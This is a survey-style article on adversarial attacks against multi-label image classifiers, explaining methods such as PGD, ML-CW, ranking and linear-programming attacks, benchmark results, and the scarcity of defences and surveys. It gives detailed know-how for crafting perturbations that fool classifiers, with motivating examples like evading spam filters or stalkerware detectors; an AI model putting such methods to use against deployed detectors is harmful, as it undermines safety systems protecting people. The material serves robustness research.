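# Adversarial robustness of multi-label classifiers: how far it lags behind multiclass work, and why

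## What does it mean to attack a classifier that gives several labels?

A multi-label classifier decides, for each label on a fixed list, whether it applies to an input. A photograph of a child throwing a ball for a dog should get "person", "dog" and "ball", while a photograph of a bare wall may get no labels. In the more familiar multiclass classification, a model chooses exactly one label from the list. Tagging photos, making medical diagnoses from images and recognizing everything on a road are natural multi-label tasks because a single image often shows several things.

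Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's output stays correct when someone slightly alters the input to cause an error. Researchers have studied it mostly for multiclass models, which give each input one label. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019), one of the early papers on multi-label models, gives the example of a spammer who wants an image filter to miss the advertisement in a picture but still recognise the landscape, so that the picture reaches people who like landscapes. This goal can be defined only for a classifier that can give an image more than one label.

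### Labels that compete and labels that do not

Both kinds of classifier usually compute a real-valued score $f_c(x)$ for each label $c$ of an input $x$. A multiclass model then applies the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

which makes the probabilities sum to one, and returns the label with the highest. A multi-label model applies the sigmoid function to each score separately,

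$$p_c = \sigma(f_c(x)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_c(x)}},$$

and returns every label whose probability reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. The change can be as small as it sounds: Song and colleagues took Inception v3, a network built for multiclass work, swapped its softmax layers for sigmoid ones and retrained it.

Suppose the scores for "person", "dog" and "ball" are 2, 1 and −1, and an attacker lowers the first to −0.5 without changing the others. Under softmax, "person" falls from 0.71 to 0.16 and "dog" rises from 0.26 to 0.74, although the score for "dog" is the same. Under the sigmoid, "person" falls from 0.88 to 0.38 and is no longer predicted, while "dog" stays at 0.73 and "ball" at 0.27.

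In practice, an attack rarely changes only one score, because all the labels depend on the same pixels and mostly on the same internal features. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, by Mahmood and Elhamifar, notes that turning off the present label in a multiclass model automatically turns on another, whereas an attack on one label in a multi-label model may change none, some or all of the rest. For example, turning off "pedestrian" might turn on "bike" and "stop sign" and turn off "road". Part of the reason is that models learn label correlations in training, meaning which labels tend to occur together, exclude one another or imply one another.

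A multi-label model also has far more possible outputs than a multiclass one. With 20 labels, it has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, instead of 20. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2019) use this count in *Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks* to explain why the task is hard. As the number of labels grows, causing any error gets easier, because an attacker can target whichever label is easiest to flip, but producing one exact label set gets harder, because every label must land on the intended side of its threshold at the same time. Many of the million sets are also implausible. A defender could notice an output with "car" but without "vehicle", because it lacks semantic consistency, meaning agreement with known relations between labels.

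The usual training loss takes no account of such relations. It is binary cross-entropy summed over the labels, with $y_c = 1$ if label $c$ is truly present and 0 if it is absent:

$$L(x,y) = -\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\big].$$

Each term concerns one label. A mistake on "car" costs the same whether or not the model got "vehicle" right.

### Budgets, access and projected gradient descent

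The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack on a trained model through its inputs an evasion attack, and the altered input an adversarial example. The alteration has to be small, so researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

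A perturbation budget means little without its norm and pixel scale. Mahmood and Elhamifar allow an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is imperceptible and equals about two and a half steps on the usual 0–255 scale. A colour image 448 pixels square has 602,112 values, and if all of them move by 0.01, the change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 7.8. Song and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255 and report the root mean square change instead, so the figures from the two papers need converting before they can be compared.

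Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption that researchers make to test a system against the worst case. Song and colleagues make it, as do Mahmood and Elhamifar.

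The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it follows from one approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ independently between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. This single step is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε.

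The approximation holds only close to $x$, however, and a full-sized step can overshoot. PGD therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the result back whenever it strays outside the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the nearest permitted input. For $\ell_\infty$ this amounts to clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original; implementations also clip to the valid pixel range, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) spells out. The search often starts from a random point inside the budget. (It climbs the loss, despite the name: the descent is on the negative of the loss.)

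Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) largely established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they also used it for adversarial training. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. Their evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR10, multiclass datasets with ten labels each, so it doesn't show how thoroughly PGD searches a loss summed over 80 labels.

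To attack a multi-label model with PGD, one restricts the cross-entropy to the target set Ω, the labels whose predictions the attacker wants to flip. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_\Omega = \sum_{c \in \Omega} (p_c - y_c)\,\nabla_x f_c(x),$$

so every target label contributes its own direction, and these can partly cancel. The weights matter too. A label that has already flipped has $|p_c - y_c|$ near 1, and a label that the model still gets confidently right has a weight near 0, so climbing this loss puts the most effort where the attacker needs it least. Song and colleagues step downhill instead, on a loss measured against the labels the attacker wants. With cross-entropy that reverses the weighting, and the labels still holding out count most. For a single target label the sign function erases the difference. For several, two attacks that both go by the name of PGD can take different steps.

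### What the attacker may want

Multiclass attackers mostly want one of two things, a wrong answer or a particular wrong answer. The multi-label setting allows more.

The most general goal is to flip chosen labels. Song and colleagues divide the list into a set $A$ to flip (the target set), a set $B$ to hold fixed, and a remainder about which the attacker does not care. With labels coded as +1 and −1 and $h_c$ as the model's decision on label $c$, they look for the smallest change $r$ such that

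$$h_a(x+r) = -y_a \ \text{ for } a \in A, \qquad h_b(x+r) = y_b \ \text{ for } b \in B.$$

This reverses the PGD problem, since the attacker fixes the outcome and minimises the size of the change. Their experiments include removing "person", adding "sheep", flipping one present and one absent label together, and reversing all 20 labels. The set $B$ has practical uses. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) describes makers of stalking software who rework an app so that a detector misses the call recording but still reports the GPS tracking, which lets the app pass for a parental control.

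Two other goals concern the label set as a whole. An attacker may want to hide every label, so that the system reports an empty scene. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite goal of making as many labels appear as possible, ideally the entire list. They count an attack as successful when the number of predicted labels reaches a preset threshold. The thresholds start at one above the dataset's average number of labels and rise in steps set by powers of two.

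Some systems with long label lists return the $k$ highest-scoring labels instead of applying a threshold. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021) designed attacks for this case in *T$_k$ML-AP*. Their untargeted attack pushes every true label out of the top $k$, and their targeted attack fills the top $k$ with chosen false labels. Because only rank matters, a true label can drop out of the output even if its score barely changes.

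Finally, the attacker may want to flip as many labels as possible within the budget, whichever they are. Yang and colleagues formalise this goal; in slightly simplified form, the most damage an attacker can do to one input is

$$C^*(x) = \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \ \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[h_j(x+r) \neq y_j\big].$$

The classifier's attackability is the expected value of $C^*$ over inputs. Computing it exactly is NP-hard because it requires a search over combinations of labels.

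Here, "untargeted attack" means this last goal, but definitions vary in the literature. Song and colleagues count a non-targeted attack as successful as soon as one label is wrong, while Hu and colleagues require that no true label remain in the top $k$. A success rate for "untargeted" attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Datasets, target models and metrics

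Much of the experimental work uses four image collections. The label and image counts below come from *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, a general survey by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026). The last column follows from the label counts.

| Dataset | Labels | Training images | Possible label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20 | 5,011 | about $10^{6}$ |
| MS-COCO | 80 | 82,081 | about $10^{24}$ |
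| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 150,000 | about $2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| OpenImages (v6) | 9,600 | 9,000,000 | about $10^{2890}$ |

VOC also has a 2012 edition with the same 20 labels. NUS-WIDE consists of web images tagged by users, and OpenImages is missing many of its training labels. Few labels apply to any one picture, even when the list is long. MS-COCO images have about 2.9 labels on average. Attack papers sometimes extend the lists. Mahmood and Elhamifar, for example, added parent categories such as "vehicle" from the lexical database WordNet, which brought VOC to 35 labels and NUS-WIDE to 116.

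Attacks often target models that use ML-GCN, ASL or ML-Decoder, none of which is recent. ML-GCN, from Chen and colleagues, links labels in a graph according to how often they occur together. A graph convolutional network then passes information along these links to generate a set of interdependent classifiers, one for each label. *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) proposed ASL, a training loss that gives less weight to absent labels the model already rejects easily, since these would otherwise outweigh the few present ones. ML-Decoder is an attention-based output stage that handles labels in groups, which keeps it workable with very long label lists.

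Most of the metrics build on three counts, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a paper on certified defence, defines label by label. A true positive is a label that is both present and predicted, a false positive is predicted but absent, and a false negative is present but not predicted. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are present, and recall is the share of present labels that are predicted. Top-$k$ precision and recall treat the $k$ highest-scoring labels of each image as the prediction, and $k$ is often three. With $k = 3$, an image with one true label has a precision of at most one third, however good the model is.

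Mean average precision (mAP) starts from a ranking. For one label, sort all $M$ test images by their score, let $P_k$ and $R_k$ be the precision and recall among the first $k$ images, and compute

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1}).$$

If two of four images contain a dog and they rank first and third by their "dog" score, the average precision for "dog" is $1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.83$. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all labels. On unaltered images, ML-GCN reaches an mAP of 94.0% on VOC 2007 and 83.0% on MS-COCO, according to *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks and Graph Transformers in Computer Vision* (2022). The calculation uses no threshold, so an attack that lowers every image's "dog" score by the same amount can remove the label from the output without changing its average precision.

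Hamming loss is the fraction of individual label decisions that are wrong. Exact match is much stricter and counts an image as correct only if every label is right. Liu and colleagues use exact match to define a correct classification. If an attack hides all three true labels of an MS-COCO image, exact match fails and recall is zero, but the Hamming loss is only 3/80, or under 4%. Song and colleagues score their targeted attacks against the labels the attacker wanted, so in their results a low Hamming loss means that the attack worked.

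## How far behind multiclass work is it, and what do the surveys show?

Attacks on multi-label models began roughly four years after attacks on multiclass models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method in 2014, and Song and colleagues adapted it to multi-label models in 2018. The gap was only two years for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated size limit can push performance below a stated level. Jia and colleagues published a certificate for the top-$k$ predictions of multiclass models in 2020, and *MultiGuard* provided one for multi-label models in 2022.

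The gap in volume is much larger. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) searched the engineering library IEEE Xplore for "adversarial" and "attack" and found over 1,000 articles from 2021 and over 1,200 from 2022.

Few papers study the adversarial robustness of multi-label classifiers. The table below counts 21, drawn from the related-work sections of two 2024 papers and from keyword searches up to December 2026. One of the two papers is by Liu and colleagues, and the other, *LESSON*, presents an attack on systems that locate falsified readings in a power grid. Each work counts once, under its main contribution to multi-label robustness, and a paper with both theory and a defence counts as a defence.

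| Period | Attacks | Empirical defences | Certified defences | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024–October 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date uncertain | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At most eleven of these works can date from 2021 or 2022, about half a percent of the number Wang, Sun and colleagues found for those two years. Both figures are rough. The IEEE search covered only one library, and it included attacks on speech, networks and many other targets besides multiclass image models. The table surely misses papers too, probably more defences than attacks, because a paper on robust training may not have "attack" in its title. It is least reliable for certified defences after May 2025. Still, even if the table missed nine out of ten papers, the multi-label share would rise to only about 5%.

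The numbers are so small that a few decisions about what to include can change a whole column. A simple keyword count would include two works that the table does not list. *To Encourage or to Restrict*, a talk abstract, overlaps with the 2020 attackability paper by Yang, Han and Zhang. Both define attackability, give a greedy way to estimate it and give an upper bound on the risk. Listing the abstract separately would double the theory column. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) uses adversarial training in a multi-label setting, but its purpose is to smooth the boundaries between similar verbs in image recognition, so the table leaves it out.

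### Where the record is thin

A handful of teams developed the early attacks. According to Liu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues framed the search for a perturbation as a linear programme and also studied how to hide every label. Hu and colleagues attacked top-$k$ lists in 2021. Kong and colleagues used differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that needs no gradients. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) uses known relations between labels.

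Since 2024, researchers have extended the attacks to new goals and new kinds of data. Mahmood and Elhamifar worked on flipping chosen labels without changing the rest, and Mahmood's later *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) covers perturbations that work across many images. Other papers cover text (*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, 2025), medical scans (*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, 2026) and graphs (*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, 2026).

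Three more attack papers are hard to date. *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues) uses label correlation to keep the perturbation small. *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues) adapts multi-class black-box attacks to multi-label models. *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* (Su, Wu and Zhu) refines top-$k$ attacks with a more detailed measure of how badly an attack has failed.

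Sixteen attacks in eight years is not many, and much of the technique comes from multiclass work. Liu and colleagues compared nine attacks, eight of which were adapted from multiclass methods, four by Song and colleagues and four by another team. The ninth, the linear-programming attack, began as a multi-label method. The research community is also small, with at least six of the 21 works coming from three groups: Wenjian Luo's at the Harbin Institute of Technology, the trio of Yang, Han and Zhang, and Mahmood with his collaborators.

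There are only four defences. Melacci and colleagues used domain knowledge about labels to counter attacks, in a paper first titled *Can domain knowledge alleviate adversarial attacks in multi-label classifiers?* Yang, Han and Zhang followed their attackability paper with *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021), which adds a penalty during training to stop an attack on one label from spreading to others. The other two certify robustness, *MultiGuard* against small changes to the whole image and *PatchDEMUX* against adversarial patches. Song and colleagues also sketched a defence at the end of their attack paper, but called it "unpolished".

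The evidence suggests that multi-label defences lag further behind multiclass work than multi-label attacks do, though it doesn't show how much further. General work on defences is large enough to need its own surveys, such as *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), and Wang, Sun and colleagues list a 2022 survey of adversarial training alone. A survey of multi-label defences would have about four papers to cover. Multi-label work also has four attacks for every defence, and the earlier list in *LESSON* has five papers on attacks, two on defences and one on theory. These ratios are weaker evidence, because attacks may outnumber defences in multiclass work too, and Wang, Sun and colleagues do not split their totals.

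Top venues evidently accept both attacks on multi-label classifiers and defenses for them. Attack papers appeared at the leading computer-vision conferences ICCV in 2021 and CVPR in 2024 and 2025, and the attack by Su and colleagues is in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*, a major journal. *MultiGuard*, a defense, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference of similar standing to ICCV and CVPR.

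Multi-label research lags most clearly in evaluation. It has no counterpart to RobustBench, the public leaderboard for multiclass defences. Liu and colleagues compare nine attacks across two models and four datasets, but neither model has a defence, so the results can be used to rank attacks but not to tell which defences work.

Newer papers also keep adding attack goals that are hard to compare. The chest X-ray attack targets a classifier for 15 diseases and is described as untargeted because it tries to make the classifier miss every disease that is present. An output with no diseases would meet that goal, but the attack's loss is the negative of the cross-entropy against the true labels, which also rewards false diagnoses. The text attack minimises the overlap between the old and new label sets, so an empty output would also fully meet its goal. Under the attackability measure of Yang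 and colleagues, hiding three true labels in a 15-label problem scores only three.

Multi-label research lags behind a multiclass field that has its own gaps in evaluation. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 400 papers and concluded that the field needed standard certification procedures or effective benchmarks.

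### What the surveys cover

The most recent broad survey of multi-label image classification, by Zhu and colleagues (July 2026), leaves out adversarial attacks. It reviews a decade of deep-learning methods and names five key challenges: small objects, bias from context, the poorly understood behaviour of attention, prompt learning, and new architectures. Its 265 references include none of the 21 works in the table, and its supplement on datasets, networks and metrics does not mention attacks.

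A few passages come close to discussing adversarial robustness. Zhu and colleagues cite a method that uses "adversarial learning" to cope with occlusion, where one object partly hides another, but this is a training technique that involves no attack on the model. They also mention an automated tool for black-box testing and suggest measuring how stable each label's prediction is when the background changes. That measurement resembles a robustness test, but it changes the context instead of having an attacker search for the worst case.

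The omission is more striking because Zhu and colleagues expect multi-label models to move into specialised fields such as chest X-rays and want them to be trustworthy enough for safety-critical use. The diffusion-based attack on chest X-ray classifiers came out a month later.

The 2024 survey of learning from incomplete labels has the same gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Incomplete Multi-label Learning*, cover training data in which some labels are unknown. They describe six challenges:

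- too little supervision;
- distorted label correlations;
- imbalance between labels;
- false labels;
- the choice of assumptions;
- the cost of selecting a model.

They then propose four open problems and three promising techniques, and none of the seven is about attacks. "Robust" in their survey means robust to wrong labels in the training data. A method that handles wrong labels need not help against an attacker who alters inputs after training.

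General surveys of adversarial robustness, by contrast, cover attacks in detail but focus on classifiers that give one label per input. Wang, Sun and colleagues define an example as an input with a single true class, and a targeted attack by the single class that the attacker wants. They compare their survey with eleven earlier ones by whether each covers digital attacks, physical attacks, defences, detection and transferability (whether an attack built on one model works on another), but not by how many labels the models return.

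Wang, Ai and colleagues divide the subject differently, separating deliberate attacks from accidental corruption such as blur or rain, and formal verification from testing. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* organises defences around two tasks, image classification and object detection. Multi-label classification falls between these tasks because it can identify several things in one picture, as detection does, but doesn't locate them. Such surveys may still include individual multi-label papers under other headings, but readers can't use the categories to find them.

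There may be no survey devoted to multi-label attacks. A web search in late 2026 found none, though one search is weak evidence. The supplement by Zhu and colleagues lists eleven earlier surveys of multi-label learning, on topics such as imbalance, feature selection and very long label lists, but none has a title about attacks. For now, the best overviews for a newcomer are the few paragraphs of related work in *LESSON* and in the paper by Liu and colleagues.

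### What researchers say about the neglect

Researchers have said the field is neglected since it began. Song and colleagues began by noting that most work dealt with multiclass problems. In 2021, Yang, Han and Zhang called the vulnerability of multi-label models "rarely explored". In 2024, *LESSON* described multi-label research as "much less" than single-label research. That same year, Mahmood and Elhamifar wrote of "much less attention", and Liu and colleagues found "relatively little work".

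All these remarks come from people explaining why their own paper was needed, so they aren't independent measurements. Ma and colleagues wrote the opposite, that the vulnerabilities of multi-label models "have been paid much attention". They justified their own paper by saying that existing attacks made too little use of label correlation, which was the gap their method filled.

Some of the statements are also too broad. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) describes existing universal methods, which find one perturbation that works on many images, as focused on multiclass models. But Hu and colleagues included a universal attack on top-$k$ multi-label models in 2021. The 2025 paper still made an advance, because the earlier attack was untargeted and the new method lets the attacker choose which combination of labels to attack.

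The financial-crime paper from October 2026 attacks networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using a smooth loss in place of accuracy. The losses it builds on "assume mutually exclusive classes", so it introduces its own. For a label with true value $y$ (1 or 0) and score $z$, let $m = (2y-1)z$, which is positive when the model is right. The attacker lowers the average of $\sigma(m)$ over all nodes and labels.

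The slope of this function is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which peaks at 0.25 at the decision threshold and falls below 0.02 once $m$ reaches 4 or −4. Labels close to flipping therefore influence the attack most, and those that have already flipped or are out of reach have little influence.

In 2018, Song and colleagues had already used a loss that scores each label separately. Its term for each label drops to zero once that label reaches the value the attacker wants. The graph researchers lacked a connection to this earlier work more than they lacked a technique, and a survey of multi-label attacks could close that kind of gap.

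## How are multi-label attacks built, and how well do they work?

Most multi-label attacks reuse the search procedure of a multiclass attack but must meet requirements on several labels at once. A linear model small enough to solve by hand shows how these requirements can conflict.

### A linear example with three labels

Take the earlier scores of 2 for "person", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ball". The model predicts a label when its score is zero or more, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.5. Suppose the input consists of only two numbers, which the attacker changes by $r_1$ and $r_2$:

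$$f_{\text{person}} = 2 + 3r_1 + r_2, \qquad f_{\text{dog}} = 1 + 3r_1, \qquad f_{\text{ball}} = -1 - 1.5\,r_2 .$$

To remove "person" with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change, the attacker lowers both numbers by 0.5 (strictly, slightly more). The score for "person" drops to 0. "Dog" also depends on the first number, so its score drops to −0.5 and that label is removed too. The score for "ball" rises to −0.25, so it stays absent.

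To keep the "dog" label, the attacker cannot let $r_1$ go below −1/3. Removing "person" then takes an $r_2$ of −1 or lower, which doubles the size of the perturbation. It also raises the score for "ball" to 0.5, so the model adds that label. Keeping "ball" out would require $r_2$ to stay above −2/3, so both conditions cannot hold. In this model, no perturbation of any size removes "person" and leaves the other two labels unchanged.

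A third input number can resolve the conflict. If the score for "ball" also contains a term $+r_3$, the attacker lowers that number by slightly more than 0.5 and achieves every target label. Colour images have far more pixel values than labels, so contradictions should be rare. However, a perturbation budget brings them back. In this example, any limit below 1 makes the attack impossible again.

The same side effect occurs in real classifiers. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) applied several separate classifiers to the same photographs. Attacking only the gender classifier reduced the glasses classifier's accuracy from 98.69% to 88.42%. For linear classifiers, they found the smallest perturbation exactly, with one constraint for each classifier to fool or protect. For neural networks, they added a term to the attack's loss that rewards correct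 answers from the protected classifiers.

### Attacks on thresholds and attacks on rankings

In a neural network, the scores are nonlinear functions of the pixels, so an attacker can only approximate a solution. Song and colleagues proposed two frameworks in 2018 and adapted two iterative methods to each. The classification framework, described earlier, aims to flip the labels in a set $A$ and keep those in a set $B$ unchanged. The ranking framework ignores thresholds and requires only that the scores be in a certain order.

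Their most successful method for classification, ML-CW, adapts a multiclass attack by Carlini and Wagner. Let $s_c$ be +1 if the attacker wants label $c$ to be present and −1 if not. The attacker then minimises

$$\|r\| + \lambda \sum_{c \in A \cup B} \max\big(0,\ s_c\,(0.5 - p_c(x+r))\big).$$

A label adds nothing to the sum once it is on the wanted side. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the remaining errors count relative to the size of the perturbation. It starts at 100,000. After each search of up to 1,000 steps, the algorithm multiplies $\lambda$ by ten or halves it, depending on whether the attack worked. After ten searches, the attacker keeps the perturbation that meets the most constraints.

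ML-DeepFool, the other classification method, replaces each probability with its linear approximation and computes a step with a pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest solution to a set of linear equations. The constraints are inequalities, but the method treats them as equations, so it moves every label in $A$ and $B$ exactly to its threshold, including labels that only had to stay absent. This probably helps explain why ML-DeepFool produced the largest perturbations in the general tests. It is also not guaranteed to converge, so Song and colleagues stopped it after 20 rounds.

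For the ranking framework, let $\Omega^-$ be the labels that should end up absent and $\Omega^+$ those that should end up present. If these two sets cover the whole list, the Rank I attack minimises

$$\|r\| + \lambda \max\Big(0,\ \max_{\alpha \in \Omega^-} e^{f_\alpha(x+r)} - \min_{\beta \in \Omega^+} e^{f_\beta(x+r)}\Big).$$

The scores $f$ in this formula are probabilities. The loss can be zero before the attack has succeeded. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to turn off the second. That label already ranks below the third, so the loss is zero and the attack changes nothing. Rank II fixes this by also requiring a removed label to rank below labels that were absent all along, and an added label to rank above those that were present.

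Song and colleagues tested the attacks on their retrained Inception v3. On unaltered images, the model had an mAP of 92.4% on VOC 2007 and 93.2% on VOC 2012, with a Hamming loss of about 5%, or about one wrong label per image. They attacked only images for which the model got all 20 labels right. One test targeted one present and one absent label, with the other 18 held fixed. The other test targeted all 20 labels. The table gives the share of target labels that each attack flipped.

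| Attack | Two labels, VOC 2007 | Two labels, VOC 2012 | All 20, VOC 2007 | All 20, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| ML-DeepFool | 29% | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| ML-CW | 95% | 98% | 45% | 95% |
| Rank I | 81% | 80% | 16% | 10% |
| Rank II | 100% | 99% | 12% | 10% |

ML-CW, a strong iterative attack, needed a root mean square change of only about 2.4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 1% of the range, to flip two labels. Trying to flip all 20 took roughly four times as large a change, and on VOC 2007 more than half the labels still did not flip. Song and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two VOC editions, which is puzzling because the labels and architecture are the same and the clean accuracy is nearly the same.

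The full-reversal results understate how well the ranking attacks worked. Both put the labels almost perfectly in the order the attacker wanted, with an mAP of at least 0.99, but most probabilities stayed on the original side of 0.5. When the goal was to remove "person" from 100 images, Rank I failed on 98 because it stopped as soon as "person" ranked below the other present labels, while Rank II succeeded on all 100. ML-CW succeeded on 93, but typically left the probability of "person" only just below 0.5. Such narrow successes may be fragile. When Song and colleagues saved attacked images as JPEGs, the compression undid much of the effect, though less reliably for larger perturbations.

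### One linear constraint per label

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, started from the same linear approximation as ML-DeepFool but kept the inequalities. Let $\ell_c(x)$ be the loss on label $c$, measured against the value the attacker wants, and let $\tau_c$ be that loss at the threshold. The attacker solves

$$\min_{z,\,r}\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad -z \le r_i \le z \ \text{ for every pixel value } i, \qquad \nabla \ell_c(x)\cdot r \ \le\ \tau_c - \ell_c(x) \ \text{ for every label } c .$$

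The variable $z$ is an upper limit on every pixel change, so minimising it minimises the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If a label still has to flip, the right-hand side is negative and forces a change. If a label already has the target value, the right-hand side is positive, and its score can change as long as it does not reach the threshold. Standard software can solve these linear programmes, but they are large, with one unknown for every pixel value. When Liu and colleagues tested the method in 2024, the computation limited them to 200 images per dataset instead of 1,000.

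The constraints have no joint solution when some non-negative weighted sum of them cancels every $r_i$ on the left and leaves a negative number on the right. In the example with two input numbers, the constraints for removing "person", keeping "dog" and keeping "ball" absent are

$$3r_1 + r_2 \le -2, \qquad -3r_1 \le 1, \qquad -1.5\,r_2 \le 1 .$$

Adding the first two and two thirds of the third gives $0 \le -\tfrac13$, which is false. In a network, this can happen if the gradients of several labels line up, or if the attacker also limits $r$ to a budget or the valid pixel range. Even an exact solution to the linear programme may fail on the real network, because the approximation worsens as the perturbation grows.

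Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that their attack performs competitively with significantly smaller distortions than earlier methods. Later tests also found smaller distortions, but their results for attack performance were less favorable. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel reports that both linear methods fail to flip large numbers of labels. In one MS-COCO photograph, one flipped 8 of the 80 labels and the other 12. ML-CW flipped 78, but it has no fixed budget and left visible marks.

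When an attack has a limited budget, trying to flip every label can waste it. As a baseline, van Thiel used MI-FGSM, an iterated fast gradient sign method with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the earlier ones. With cross-entropy over all 80 labels and a budget of 0.02, the attack moved 14 labels in one image a long way, to probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, without flipping any of them.

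Two remedies use the budget more selectively. One reshapes the loss to favour labels the attacker can still flip, and produced up to 61% more flips than the baseline. The other attacks only a subset of labels, chosen by how easily each one flips and which ones change together, and produced up to 131% more. The greedy search of Yang, Han and Zhang also looks for a large set of labels that can flip together.

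### Hiding everything, showing everything and changing the top k

Hiding all of an image's labels usually takes only one or two flips, because few labels apply to any one image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2021) introduced this goal in *Hiding All Labels for Multi-label Images*. The attacker has no present labels to preserve and only has to keep absent labels absent. Black-box attacks can also achieve this goal. Most of the attacks in *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* (2025) hid all labels on more than 60% of images with ML-GCN and more than 30% with ML-LIW, which is Liu and colleagues' name for Song's Inception model.

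Making the classifier output every label is much harder. The MS-COCO images that Liu and colleagues attacked had 1.6 labels on average, so the attacker had to add about 78. The next table shows how often the three strongest methods made the classifier output the full list.

| Model | Dataset | PGD | MI-FGSM | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN | VOC 2007 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ML-GCN | VOC 2012 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
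| ML-GCN | NUS-WIDE | 0% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| ML-GCN | MS-COCO | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2007 | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| ML-LIW | VOC 2012 | 53.3% | 97.3% | 42.2% |
| ML-LIW | NUS-WIDE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-LIW | MS-COCO | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the nine attacks, only MI-FGSM and ML-CW made ML-GCN output all 81 NUS-WIDE labels. PGD made it output 33 labels on 87.8% of the images, but 65 labels on only 9.8%. The linear-programming attack and ML-DeepFool never produced the full set of labels on any dataset.

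Despite the zeros for ML-LIW, ML-CW made at least 65 labels appear on every image in both NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO. It never made the full list appear, which suggests that a few labels blocked it each time. This resistance is not obviously a strength, because ML-LIW was the poorer classifier. Its Hamming loss on MS-COCO was 8.6%, or about seven wrong labels per image, against 1.5% for ML-GCN.

The attack settings also differed. PGD took up to 40 steps of 0.002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while MI-FGSM took steps five times as large, so some of MI-FGSM's lead may come from its looser setting. The one-step fast gradient sign method never produced a full list, even though it moved pixel values by 0.3, far more than the 0.08 that PGD's steps could add up to. It failed because it could not recompute the gradient along the way.

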